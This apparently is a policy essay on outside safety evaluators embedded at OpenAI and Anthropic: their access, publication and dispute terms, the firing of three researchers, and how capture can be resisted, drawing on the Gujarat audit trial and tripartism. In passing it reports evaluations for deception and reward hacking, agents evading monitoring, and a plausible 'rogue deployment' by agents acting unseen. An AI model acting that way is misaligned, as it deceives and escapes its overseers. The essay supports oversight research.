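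Goodfire will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, and the "primary audience" for its work is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, though it will also publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work, and relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. The work may well make models safer, but its main purpose is to advise OpenAI, so it gives the public less of an outside check than the other three firms' assessments do.

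### Transluce's terms in detail

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one agreement in unusual detail. Transluce will assess both OpenAI's models and the tests that OpenAI runs on them after their initial training to look for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task properly).

Transluce's staff get six weeks on site from early December, including the Christmas holidays. They can use a handful of OpenAI models, including at least one internal-only model, and read the raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. They can also review selected tests, many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and OpenAI's documents arguing that its models are safe. They may also run some of their own tests.

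Transluce can request more access as it goes along, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Publishing the refusals gives OpenAI some reason to grant requests, but readers still won't know what was in the withheld material.

Neither Transluce nor its staff accept payment for the pilot. OpenAI pays for computing and provides devices and a temporary workspace. It must also approve each team member, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are ordinary grounds for screening visitors to a secure office, but a company could also use them to keep out an awkward critic. Transluce has promised to report rejected requests for access, but not rejected staff.

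Under the publication terms, Transluce controls its report, with two exceptions. OpenAI sees the report in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information". Transluce can say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models, so its public findings will cover only released models.

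The full, unredacted report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. The committee is also the highest level of the dispute process. Transluce first raises a disagreement with its contact at OpenAI, then with executives and the committee, and can approach the committee directly if that fails. This is better than giving the last word to the managers whose work is under review. But the committee is still part of OpenAI's own board, and if it read an alarming report and did nothing, the public might never know.

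Transluce intends to describe its working conditions using AEF-1, and says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI and Transluce plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, but have not settled the details. Transluce may therefore be writing up the pilot while negotiating for the access it wants.

### The terms compared

The table applies the seven questions to five of these arrangements. It leaves out Faculty, whose terms were unsettled in October, and Goodfire, which works mainly for OpenAI's researchers. A dash means that the announcements and news reports cited above do not give the term.

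| | METR at Anthropic | SecureBio at Anthropic | METR at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who pays** | METR takes no fee | — | METR takes no fee | — | No fee; OpenAI covers computing and equipment |
| **Who picks the staff** | Anthropic chose the group | Anthropic chose the group | OpenAI chose the group | OpenAI chose the group | OpenAI chose the group and approves each person |
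| **Who sets the questions** | METR, on risks, incidents and practices | Review covers one chapter of a risk report | METR, within one training run | Both sides agreed four claims | Review covers OpenAI's alignment tests |
| **What they can see** | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see | Limited access | Model versions and records from that run | Agreed models, data and periods | A few models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
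| **Whom they can speak to** | Staff, with Anthropic's encouragement | — | — | Staff OpenAI selects | Staff OpenAI approves |
| **Who controls publication** | METR, subject to narrow redactions | Anthropic must approve | — | Apollo, subject to redactions and attestation | Transluce, subject to redactions; nothing on internal-only models |
| **Who settles disputes** | METR can object in public | — | — | Apollo can explain its limits in public | OpenAI executives, then a board committee |

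METR has the same expertise and reputation at both companies, but can see much more at Anthropic. An evaluator's terms of access therefore depend on what the developer will accept as well as on its own standing, and no law sets a minimum. In all five arrangements, the developer chose the evaluator.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

A right to interview employees is of little use if they are afraid to talk. In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

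OpenAI said an internal investigation had found that the three researchers mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. It accused them of, among other things, passing confidential material to an outside safety organisation, but early reports did not identify the material or the recipient, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. On 9 October OpenAI's research leaders said there had been a "significant breach of trust" beyond anything the researchers had described. They also said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* printed the statement in full.

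The researchers gave a very different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, verbally and without details, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his warnings that developers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said the company had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied leaking its intellectual property. The Indian Express reported both accounts in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

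Wang's case involved an executive's email. According to Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, she said that an IT error had left it available to her, and that she had opened it accidentally and reported it within minutes. On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's leadership, including the Safety and Security Committee. They said they did not believe their dealings with outsiders had gone beyond their job mandates, and asked the company to protect open discussion of safety.

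Outsiders cannot settle this because OpenAI has not published its evidence, and the researchers may not know everything the investigation found. Mowshowitz reported in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most people outside the company who discussed the case believed the researchers, but most of them had not seen the evidence either. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone whose job is to talk to METR might still hand over a document that company rules prohibit sharing.

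Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, but the November agreement shows that it did not pull back altogether. The dismissals' effect on other employees may last longer, because they cannot tell from either side's statement which conversations with an evaluator could get them fired. OpenAI's list of approved contacts may help a little, since the people on it know they are allowed to talk, but the company would also know from it whom to suspect if something embarrassing came out.

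### Altman's September pledge

On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" was "a great idea", and critics took this as a promise. Many thought the November pilot fell well short. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors had narrow tasks and that only two groups seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

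Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that OpenAI could set different terms for each assessor and had the final say over much of what they would investigate. Mowshowitz was pleased with the choice of evaluators and pleased that OpenAI had invited them voluntarily, but he concluded that the pilot did not meet the pledge.

OpenAI answered that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. Its spokesperson told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list. Assessors also have a process for getting official statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

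The critics are right about the pledge, whatever the merits of the pilot. Transluce itself says that its access is not employee-like, and Apollo Research called its project a pilot *towards* embedded evaluations. In September, Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) had argued that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. Anthropic's agreement with METR also shows that a developer can give at least six people something close to this.

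OpenAI's point about standards is weaker than it sounds. Evaluators had published AEF-1, METR had set out a detailed proposal in October, and the open letter listed minimum conditions, but developers had not agreed to follow any standard. OpenAI has a better defence if the pilot is judged against the White House Accord, which OpenAI said the pilot supports. The Accord calls for an outside assessment of safety controls but does not guarantee any particular access.

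A pilot can reasonably start small, and the terms have improved since the summer. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose redactions in the July review, but Apollo and Transluce can publicly explain how redactions affect their conclusions. The assessment planned with Transluce for 2027 will be a good test of whether OpenAI meant what it said about deepening access.

### Protecting secrets and hiding findings

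Developers have good reason to keep model designs and customers' names out of public reports, since a rival could copy a design and customers have a right to privacy. Evaluators can usually report that a model deceived its users without revealing either, so omitting these details from reports takes little away from them. Legal privilege is a little more dangerous because, although it protects honest legal advice, a company could send its incident reports through its lawyers and then claim that evaluators may not read them.

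Rules about devices and offices mostly protect secrets too, since an evaluator who loses a laptop could do a great deal of damage. Having a company employee watch the evaluators is harder to justify, at least during interviews. Few people will criticise their manager in front of a colleague, so METR's October proposal was right to ask for private interviews. A rule against working at two developers at once would also make leaks less likely, but it would leave each evaluator more dependent on a single company and less able to compare developers.

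It is reasonable to give a developer time to fix a problem before publication when the finding is a security flaw that someone could exploit. Delay makes much less sense when the finding is about bad management, which no attacker can use. Either way, the delay needs a fixed end date, or a developer could keep a report private by leaving the repair unfinished.

The wording of a redaction right affects how easily a developer can abuse it. Almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so a right to request redactions of "non-public information" could reach nearly any sentence in Transluce's report. Anthropic's promise to METR of narrowly defined redactions leaves less room for abuse. Apollo's terms rule out redactions made simply because a finding is unfavourable, but OpenAI could have two reasons for wanting a paragraph removed and give only the permitted one. The right to tell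 readers that a redaction weakened the evidence is therefore valuable, even though readers still can't see what was removed.

Attestation has a similar weakness. It can stop an evaluator from publishing rumors as fact, but it also lets OpenAI decide whether to confirm an employee's account of the company's failures. Apollo can report that OpenAI refused, but readers may not be able to tell whether the account was false or just embarrassing.

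A right to approve the whole report is harder to defend. Redactions can already remove secrets, so approval mainly adds control over the conclusions and tone. Anthropic has a stronger case for caution with SecureBio, whose work concerns weapons, because a careless paragraph could help an attacker. Even so, Anthropic could remove the dangerous details without holding a veto over the rest.

The ban on publishing anything about internal-only models is the most worrying of OpenAI's terms. OpenAI has an ordinary commercial reason for it, since rivals could use results about an unreleased model to learn what is coming. But Apollo Research argued in September that the Hugging Face incident arose long before the model reached its final version, which is the one evaluators usually test, and that some of the worst risks come from models a company is using internally.

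A developer that finds a model too dangerous to release will keep it internal, as OpenAI did when it cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. Unfortunately, the ban would also stop Transluce from publishing its results on such a model while it stayed internal. The board committee would see them, but legislators, other evaluators and the public would not. OpenAI could still protect its product plans if it allowed Transluce to describe the dangerous behaviour publicly without giving the model's name or its scores on ordinary tasks.

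## How cooperation can weaken a watchdog

An evaluator with the right to publish may still be reluctant to use it. It may fear losing access or depend too heavily on whoever pays it. Its staff may hope to work for the developer, its best evidence may be confidential, and it may gradually stop asking about anything outside the review. These problems often occur together but need different remedies.

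### Fear of losing access

Evaluators have good public-interest reasons to value access. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with unpublished information about how the companies used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it concluded that a small "rogue deployment", in which agents operate by themselves and no human knows about it, was plausible, because the companies' AI agents seemed able to begin one and might have reasons to. METR could hardly have studied this using released models alone, so it has a lot to lose if developers stop giving it access.

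METR and Redwood admitted that they worried about deterring developers while editing their report on the Hugging Face attack. This is the best evidence that such fear affects what evaluators publish. Few groups would volunteer this, and if a group drops a finding altogether, outsiders have nothing to examine.

An invented example shows how the pressure works. Suppose publishing a harsh finding is worth 10 to an evaluator, in whatever units it uses to measure the good it does. Access to the developer is worth 5 a year, and the evaluator values a benefit next year at 0.8 of the same benefit now. Future access is then worth 20:

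5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.8² + 5 × 0.8³ + … = (5 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.8) = 20

If publishing brings a 60% chance of losing that access for good, the expected loss is 0.6 × 20 = 12, which is more than 10, so the group stays silent. If a law forbidding developers to drop an evaluator over its findings cuts that chance to 10%, the expected loss falls to 2 and the group publishes. With these numbers, it will publish whenever the chance of losing access is below 50%.

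The evaluator may sincerely believe that keeping quiet now will let it do more good later. But the same reasoning will apply next year, so it could keep preserving its influence without ever using it.

The example assumes that silence costs nothing, that the developer never forgives the group, that no other developer reacts, and that access keeps its value whatever the group does with it. Changing any of these can change the answer:

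- Access is worth less to a group that suppresses what it finds. If it is worth 3 a year, future access is worth 12, a 60% risk costs 7.2, and the group publishes.
- The developer may shut the group out for only a year. That year is worth 4, so a 60% risk costs 2.4.
- Someone else may reveal the finding. If there is a 30% chance of this, and exposure would cost the silent group 10 in reputation, silence costs 3. Publishing costs a net 2, so it is now slightly better.
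- Other developers may take fright too. If a second developer offers equally valuable access and is just as likely to withdraw it, the expected cost of publishing doubles to 24.

The example also leaves out the option of publishing a milder report, which is probably the most common response. Suppose a mild report is worth 6 and carries only a 10% risk. Its net value is 6 − 2 = 4, compared with 0 for silence and −2 for the harsh report. The evaluator would keep publishing, and outsiders might not notice anything wrong. If a law cut the risk of the harsh report to 40%, its net value would rise to 2, which is better than silence but still worse than the mild report. The evaluator would publish the harsh report only if the risk fell below 30%.

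A contract can reduce this risk by running for several years and by letting the developer end it early only with an outside body's approval. The developer can still decline to renew, so the risk returns as the contract nears its end. Taking the choice of evaluator away from the developer would be a stronger remedy.

### Money and the Gujarat trial

A developer that pays an evaluator has another way to punish it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an auditor with an unfavourable report has to ask, "Is my business going to dry up?" *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the strongest evidence on this problem, from a trial in the Indian state of Gujarat.

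Since 1996, Gujarat had required its most polluting plants to send the state regulator a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The rules included some sensible safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. Even so, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

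The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed 233 under new rules in 2009 and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
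- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the back-checks found that 59% did. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, almost entirely because the dirtiest plants polluted less. The share of readings within the limit did not clearly rise.

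Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants that had not chosen or paid them. The new rules therefore probably did not work simply by attracting more honest auditors.

The trial tested the new rules as a package, so it cannot show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. They also warned that the benefits might fade after two years, for example if back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

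### From factories to AI evaluators

Random assignment is the part of the trial most relevant to non-profit evaluators, because Anthropic and OpenAI chose every group now working inside them. Central payment would matter less for a group that takes no fee, although fear of losing access can replace fear of losing fees. Non-profit staff may also care more about the truth than commercial auditors do, but nobody has tested how much that protects them.

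Random assignment works best when there are many qualified auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year. METR, one of the best-known AI evaluators, has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC. AI evaluators also specialise, so a random draw could send experts on biological weapons to study a monitoring system. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when they need time to learn a client's business, and that seems right for AI.

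Back-checks would be harder to copy. In Gujarat a second team could return to the same chimney, typically about ten days later, and measure the same pollutant. A second AI evaluator could rerun a test on the same version of a model or reread a random sample of transcripts, but it would find it harder to check a judgement that a developer's safety plan is convincing, because two honest experts might disagree.

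Plants also had a reason to care about honest audits, because the regulator had cut off utilities at about 10% of them in the year before the trial. No American agency has used comparable powers against AI developers. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that a developer should not choose and pay its own auditor, but much weaker evidence that better audits alone would make the developer safer.

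Fathom, a policy non-profit, wants governments to license independent organisations to test AI companies. A bill before Congress and laws that California passed in 2026 include this idea. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, fears that without licensing, evaluators who depend on developers for revenue will start "rubber-stamping stuff". But licences may not help much if developers can choose among the licence holders. Gujarat's auditors were officially certified, and many still submitted false readings.

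### Who pays the evaluators

METR followed its no-fee policy and took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face review, according to CNBC. It also bars donations made or directed by employees of leading AI companies. These rules remove the most obvious financial pressure, but METR still relies on developers for access and free tokens.

METR has enough money from other sources to refuse developers' fees. In August 2026 it announced commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months, according to METR's *Updates*. CNBC compared this with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, though the two figures measure different things because a donor may pay a commitment over several years.

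Other evaluators are funded differently. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for work by Accenture's subsidiary Faculty, and defended this by saying the work is important and urgent. It has also said that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources, which is similar to the arrangement in Gujarat. Vals AI, a commercial evaluator that tests how models perform in particular industries, announced a $40 million funding round in August. Its investors presumably want a return, so it can't realistically refuse fees.

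### Dependence on a few donors

A group that refuses developers' money usually needs philanthropists, and a few of them may supply most of its budget. Epoch AI, a non-profit that measures AI progress, is unusually open about this. Its *Support us* page lists grants from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, totalling about $34.6 million between March 2025 and October 2026, including a single grant of $22.7 million in October 2026.

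METR's published list of supporters is longer and includes the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at the conference organiser TED), the AI Security Institute (a British government body), and several foundations, pooled funds and individuals. The list does not show how much each supporter gave, so readers cannot tell from it whether one donor gave far more than the others. The Audacious Project alone arranged about $17 million for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024).

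A philanthropist usually has no product to protect, so it has less reason than a developer to suppress a finding about a particular model, unless it owns shares in an AI company. It mainly influences which questions get studied. A donor concerned about human extinction might fund work on rogue AI generously and give nothing for work on surveillance. Evaluators that rely on the same donor may all neglect the same subject and all lose their funding in the same year. Critics can also dismiss their findings as the donor's opinions, much as Trump officials distrusted evaluators with ties to effective altruism.

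Compared with dependence on developers, dependence on donors is probably less of a threat to any single harsh report but more of a threat to the range of questions evaluators ask. A group can reduce the risk by publishing the size of each grant, asking for general support instead of money for specific projects, and arranging for large grants to end in different years. It should also keep enough in reserve to survive a year without its largest donor.

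A pooled fund would help only if no single contributor controlled it. Governments could require developers to pay into such a fund, as long as the developers had no say in who received the money.

### Staff who move to developers

METR needs people who understand the latest safety research and has to compete with developers to hire them, as elizabethbarnes explained in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*. When such people leave for a developer, they take their knowledge of the evaluator's methods with them. Those who stay may be a bigger problem, because an employee who hopes to join a developer in two years has a private reason not to embarrass it, and readers of the evaluator's published report can't see that reason.

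The evidence on whether cooperation weakens watchdogs comes mostly from studies of government regulators. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, discuss an earlier study of 96 Australian agencies that regulated business. Agencies were more likely to cooperate with companies, and less likely to prosecute them, when many inspectors had worked in the industry or when the same inspectors kept dealing with the same companies. This could be a sign of capture or of healthy cooperation, since people who expect to meet again have a reason to treat each other fairly.

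Regulators often rotate their staff to prevent capture, but this breaks up useful relationships as well as corrupt ones. Rotation would also take up much of an embedded evaluator's time, because staff may need weeks to learn a developer's internal systems. It seems better to require staff to disclose any job talks with a developer and to wait perhaps a year after reviewing it before joining it. A much longer ban might deter good people from working for evaluators. Higher pay would help too, and METR's recent fundraising should make that easier.

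### Confidential evidence

Confidentiality can make a watchdog less useful in public debate even as it gains better evidence. For example, a group might argue for years, from public evidence, that a developer's AI agents evade monitoring, then join a review and read internal logs that prove it. Mentioning the logs would break its contract. Even if it only repeats its old argument, the developer may accuse it of using confidential material, so its lawyers might advise it to avoid the subject.

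This does not always happen. According to METR, its president, Chris Painter, submitted testimony on the Hugging Face incident to the US Senate on 30 September, weeks after METR published its investigation. An evaluator can hold a developer's secrets and still speak to legislators, although the public cannot know what the evaluator left out.

Developers do have reason to worry about leaks. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. Attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and had later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believed the attackers had not reached anything sensitive.

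A group can protect its ability to speak publicly by publishing its position, with the public evidence for it, before it signs anything. It can then show later that it is repeating an old argument, not leaking a new fact. Its contract should also set an end date for secrecy and allow confidential briefings to legislators and regulators. A large group could keep its campaigners away from all confidential material, which would let them speak freely but without the group's best evidence.

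### A narrowing agenda

Every review needs a scope, and a watchdog that does many reviews can start to treat the work within that scope as its whole purpose. It hires people who are good at the tests developers request, and after a few years it may have nobody who can work on anything else. Coy and Hedeen described a similar change in community mediation.

METR's own list of updates gives a small, inconclusive example. It includes five responses to US government consultations between June 2023 and March 2025, and none since. From October 2025 to November 2026, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, three of which covered a single section. METR may have moved from advising governments on what to require towards checking what a company has written. But the government may also have asked for comments less often. METR also kept making its own proposals, including a detailed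 one in July on how outsiders should investigate AI incidents, so the list shows at most a change of emphasis.

A narrow review can mislead the public even when it is accurate. Desai points out that if major risks fall outside the review's scope, customers may mistake its limited findings for a wider endorsement. An evaluator should say near the top of each report what it did not examine. It could also reserve a fixed share of staff time for questions that no developer suggested, and compare its work each year with its original demands.

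Developers can also influence the wider policy agenda. Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande examined this form of capture in a 2024 interview study, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, which *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) cites. The study predates the embedded evaluations of 2026, so it covers only earlier industry influence on AI policy. Interviews can show how insiders think companies gain influence, but they cannot measure how often that influence changes a watchdog's conclusions.

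### Tripartism

A broader remedy is to bring in another watchdog. Ayres and Braithwaite's *Tripartism* (1991) proposed this for government regulators. For them, as for AI evaluators, a close relationship with a company makes both cooperation and capture more likely. Under tripartism, a public-interest group joins the regulator and the company. It sees everything the regulator sees, takes part in their negotiations, and can sue or prosecute if the regulator will not. A trade union's safety representative, for example, could accompany a factory inspector and take the company to court if the inspector did nothing.

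Their argument builds on a simple game by the political scientist John Scholz. A company can comply with the purpose of a pollution law or evade it, and the agency can enforce the law flexibly or insist on every rule. The table shows how much sulphur pollution falls and what the company pays:

| | Flexible agency | Strict agency |
|---|---|---|
| **Company complies** | 100 tons; $2 million | 125 tons; $4 million |
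| **Company evades** | 50 tons; $1 million | 75 tons; $3 million |

Both sides do better by cooperating (100 tons and $2 million) than by fighting (75 tons and $3 million). But in a single encounter, each can gain by taking advantage of the other. If they expect to meet again, the agency can deter the company from evasion by threatening strict enforcement.

Capture removes the threat of strict enforcement. Ayres and Braithwaite model a captured agency as one that gives some weight, *a*, to the company's interests and the remaining weight, 1 − *a*, to the public's. Suppose each side scores 5 for exploiting the other, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual conflict and 0 for being exploited. If the agency tolerates evasion, the company scores 5 and the public 0, so the agency values the result at 5*a*. If it enforces strictly, both score 1, so the agency values the result at 1. With these scores,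 the agency will tolerate evasion once *a* is above 0.2, even if it still gives 79% of the weight to the public's interests.

A little sympathy for a company can be useful, because it discourages an agency from making pointless demands when the company is already doing its best. Ayres and Braithwaite call this "efficient capture". But with the scores above, the agency stops making such demands only when *a* passes 0.4, and by then it already tolerates cheating.

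Adding a watchdog group makes capture more expensive, but one group may not be enough to prevent it. Suppose evasion saves the company $1 million, and winning over the agency or any watchdog group costs $400,000 each. Winning over the agency and one group costs $800,000, so the company still profits, as it would with the agency alone. A second group raises the cost to $1.2 million, which is more than the company would save.

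The group can also be captured. Its leaders may take bribes or hope for political careers, and another guardian appointed to watch them could be captured too. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore want the seat to be contestable. Other groups can compete for it, members can vote out leaders who have become too lenient, and dissatisfied people can start a new group. The idea comes from economics, where a lone seller may keep prices low for fear that a competitor will enter the market.

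Rivals can have an effect without taking the seat. In the early 1980s, an Australian federation of consumer groups had the resources to sit on only about 50 committees that wrote product standards. *Tripartism* reports that it sometimes declined a seat for the time being but asked for drafts and minutes. A committee that ignored consumers knew that the federation might join later.

Ayres and Braithwaite admitted that their case was purely theoretical. They also discussed a study by Scholz of safety enforcement in 34 American states, which found enforcement less effective where workers were more involved. This finding may not count against tripartism, because Scholz measured involvement by the number of complaints, and poor enforcement may well cause complaints. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* objects that the proposal underrates the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence.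 This criticism seems fair, especially because a company can win people over with friendship and flattery, which are hard to value in money.

An embedded AI evaluator is in much the same position as the regulator in tripartism, though it may look like the third party. It deals with the developer repeatedly, has to decide how strict to be, and can grow too sympathetic. Tripartism would add another watchdog with access to the same evidence and a legal right to act. Current contracts make this almost impossible because they keep the evidence confidential, so other groups cannot tell whether the evaluator has become too lenient. Developers could at least publish how they choose evaluators, give each a fixed term, and let the next one read its predecessor's unredacted reports.

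## Dual roles in earlier accountability campaigns

A watchdog that no longer trusts a review can stay and argue or leave. Campaigners against sweatshops, conflict diamonds and internet censorship all faced this choice between 1998 and 2013, in schemes they had helped create. The clothing and internet schemes were multi-stakeholder initiatives, which companies and non-governmental groups run jointly, sometimes with governments. Governments ran the diamond scheme, and campaigners took part as observers.

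### Exit and voice

The usual names for the two options, exit and voice, come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit means leaving an organisation or no longer buying from it, and voice means complaining in the hope of improving it. Loyalty keeps dissatisfied people inside, still complaining, when they could easily leave.

Exit can weaken voice, because people who leave an organisation can no longer press it from within to improve. Hirschman's example was a declining state school. The parents who care most about teaching notice the decline first and move their children to private schools. The remaining parents complain less, and the school has little reason to improve because it doesn't depend on fees. A voluntary scheme can lose its toughest critics in the same way and become more comfortable for everyone who remains.

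In a later essay with the same title as his book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman (1980) decided that the book had been too timid in recommending voice. Providers can learn what is wrong from a complaint but not from a silent departure. This matters most when nobody yet knows how to provide a good service, as with day care for small children, because the provider needs detailed criticism to learn. He also cited a Yale book that advised universities with shares in objectionable companies to sell only after argument had failed, because selling tended to involve "illusions about moral purity".

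The political theorist Brian Barry objected that leaving and speaking are separate decisions. A member can leave noisily, as watchdogs usually do, or stay and say nothing. The public should worry most about a group that stays and says nothing, because a co-opted group would do the same.

A group can also threaten to leave, but the threat works only if its departure would hurt the scheme. Suppose that losing a group would damage a scheme's credibility by 10 units, and that the concession the group wants would do the equivalent of 4 units of harm (the numbers are invented). If the scheme's managers see a 50% chance that the group will leave if refused, refusing does 5 units of harm on average, so they should concede. But if several similar groups would stay and keep the scheme respectable, losing this one might do only 3 units of harm. Refusing would then do 1.5 on average, less than the 4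 from conceding, so the managers can refuse and risk losing the group.

The group can also use the threat only once, and the managers have to believe it, which is difficult if the group's funding or reputation depends on membership.

### Clothing: the Apparel Industry Partnership

In 1996, after reports that sweatshops had made clothes sold under the name of the television presenter Kathie Lee Gifford, the Clinton White House brought clothing companies and their critics together in a group called the Apparel Industry Partnership. Clinton announced the group's first agreement in April 1997. Branigin (1997) reported in *Clinton, Garment Makers Hail Accord on Sweatshops* that the agreement aimed to end sweatshop conditions around the world and reassure American shoppers about the clothes they bought. Its code for factories banned forced and child labour, recognised the right to organise and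 limited the working week to 60 hours.

The partnership's 18 members included companies such as Nike, Reebok, Liz Claiborne and L.L. Bean. They also included two unions, one of them UNITE, which represented clothing and textile workers, and several non-governmental groups, among them the International Labor Rights Fund and the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, which represented religious investors. United Methodist News Service's *Two United Methodists help shape industry agreement aimed at sweatshops* (1997) reported that two ministers from the task force, David Schilling of the Interfaith Center and Pharis Harvey of the Labor Rights Fund, joined Clinton for the announcement. Harvey called it "a breakthrough agreement". Some human rights groups outside the partnership thought the agreement was far too weak.

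The unions and the Interfaith Center wanted companies to pay a living wage, enough to meet a family's basic needs. The code required only the legal minimum or the usual wage in the industry. The unions also wanted more frequent inspections and real protection for workers in countries that repress trade unions, such as China. Formal talks stalled in the spring of 1998. Nine of the 18 members kept negotiating informally, without UNITE or the Interfaith Center, and reached a deal that November, according to Worldwide Faith News (1998).

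The deal created the Fair Labor Association, which would accredit factory monitors and certify brands. Under the Apparel Industry Partnership's *Fair Labor Association, Charter Document* (1998), the board would have six company representatives, six representatives from unions and non-governmental groups, and a chair acceptable to both sides. The biggest decisions, such as changing the code or expelling a company, needed a two-thirds vote from each side, so three representatives from either side could block them.

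Outside monitors would inspect at least 30% of a company's main factories in the first two or three years. After that they would normally inspect 10% a year, though the association could set the figure between 5% and 15%. Each company chose an accredited monitor, paid at least half the cost and suggested which factories to inspect. The association's director could substitute riskier factories, but the charter set a presumption in favour of the company's list if it reflected the risks properly.

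Monitors could not accept a fee that depended on their findings, and the charter limited the other work they could do for the same company. Despite these protections, a monitor that wanted more business still had a reason to please the company, much like the auditors in Gujarat.

UNITE said the deal had "fatal flaws", according to Multinational Monitor's *Sweating a Labor Rights Deal* (1998). It objected that companies would choose and pay their own monitors, which was true, and that up to 95% of a company's factories would escape inspection. That figure assumed the lowest inspection rate the charter allowed and covered only a single year. UNITE also scorned a clause that told companies in countries that suppress unions not to seek the authorities' help against workers. "You can let the army in the door, but you can't call them," the union commented. Schilling objected that a clean, well-run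 and monitored factory was still a sweatshop if its workers did not earn a living wage.

The other union in the talks, which represented department store workers, also refused to sign, as did the AFL-CIO, the national union federation. But Lenore Miller of the department store workers' union called the agreement the best of its kind she had seen and said labour might still join (Greenhouse, 1998, *Two more unions reject agreement*).

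The Labor Rights Fund's board, by contrast, endorsed the deal in a very close vote, with its union representatives voting against. According to the International Labor Rights Fund (1998), the majority wanted someone inside the association to put labour's case, and hoped the unions would reconsider if the scheme succeeded. Harvey also welcomed "intense scrutiny" from the groups that had stayed out. Less than two years after joining Clinton for the announcement, he and Schilling disagreed about the deal, although they still agreed about what was wrong with the factories.

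The scheme kept the credibility the unions had given it even after they left. A day before UNITE pulled out, Clinton (1998) applauded "labor unions" in his *Statement on the Agreement on Fighting Sweatshop Practices* for helping to reach the November deal. Roberta Karp of Liz Claiborne, who co-chaired the partnership, said after the unions' rejection that "their imprimatur is on the code and the monitoring principles". She was right about the 1997 code, which the unions had helped to negotiate, but they had never approved the 1998 charter.

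The companies went ahead without them, and in June 1999 the partnership amended the charter to let colleges and universities affiliate. American universities license their names and logos to clothing companies, so they had some influence over how factories made the clothes. Students had already noticed this influence. According to Krupat (2002), in *Rethinking the Sweatshop*, a handful of organisers and student interns at UNITE conceived United Students Against Sweatshops in 1997. The group began by campaigning over the clothes in campus bookshops.

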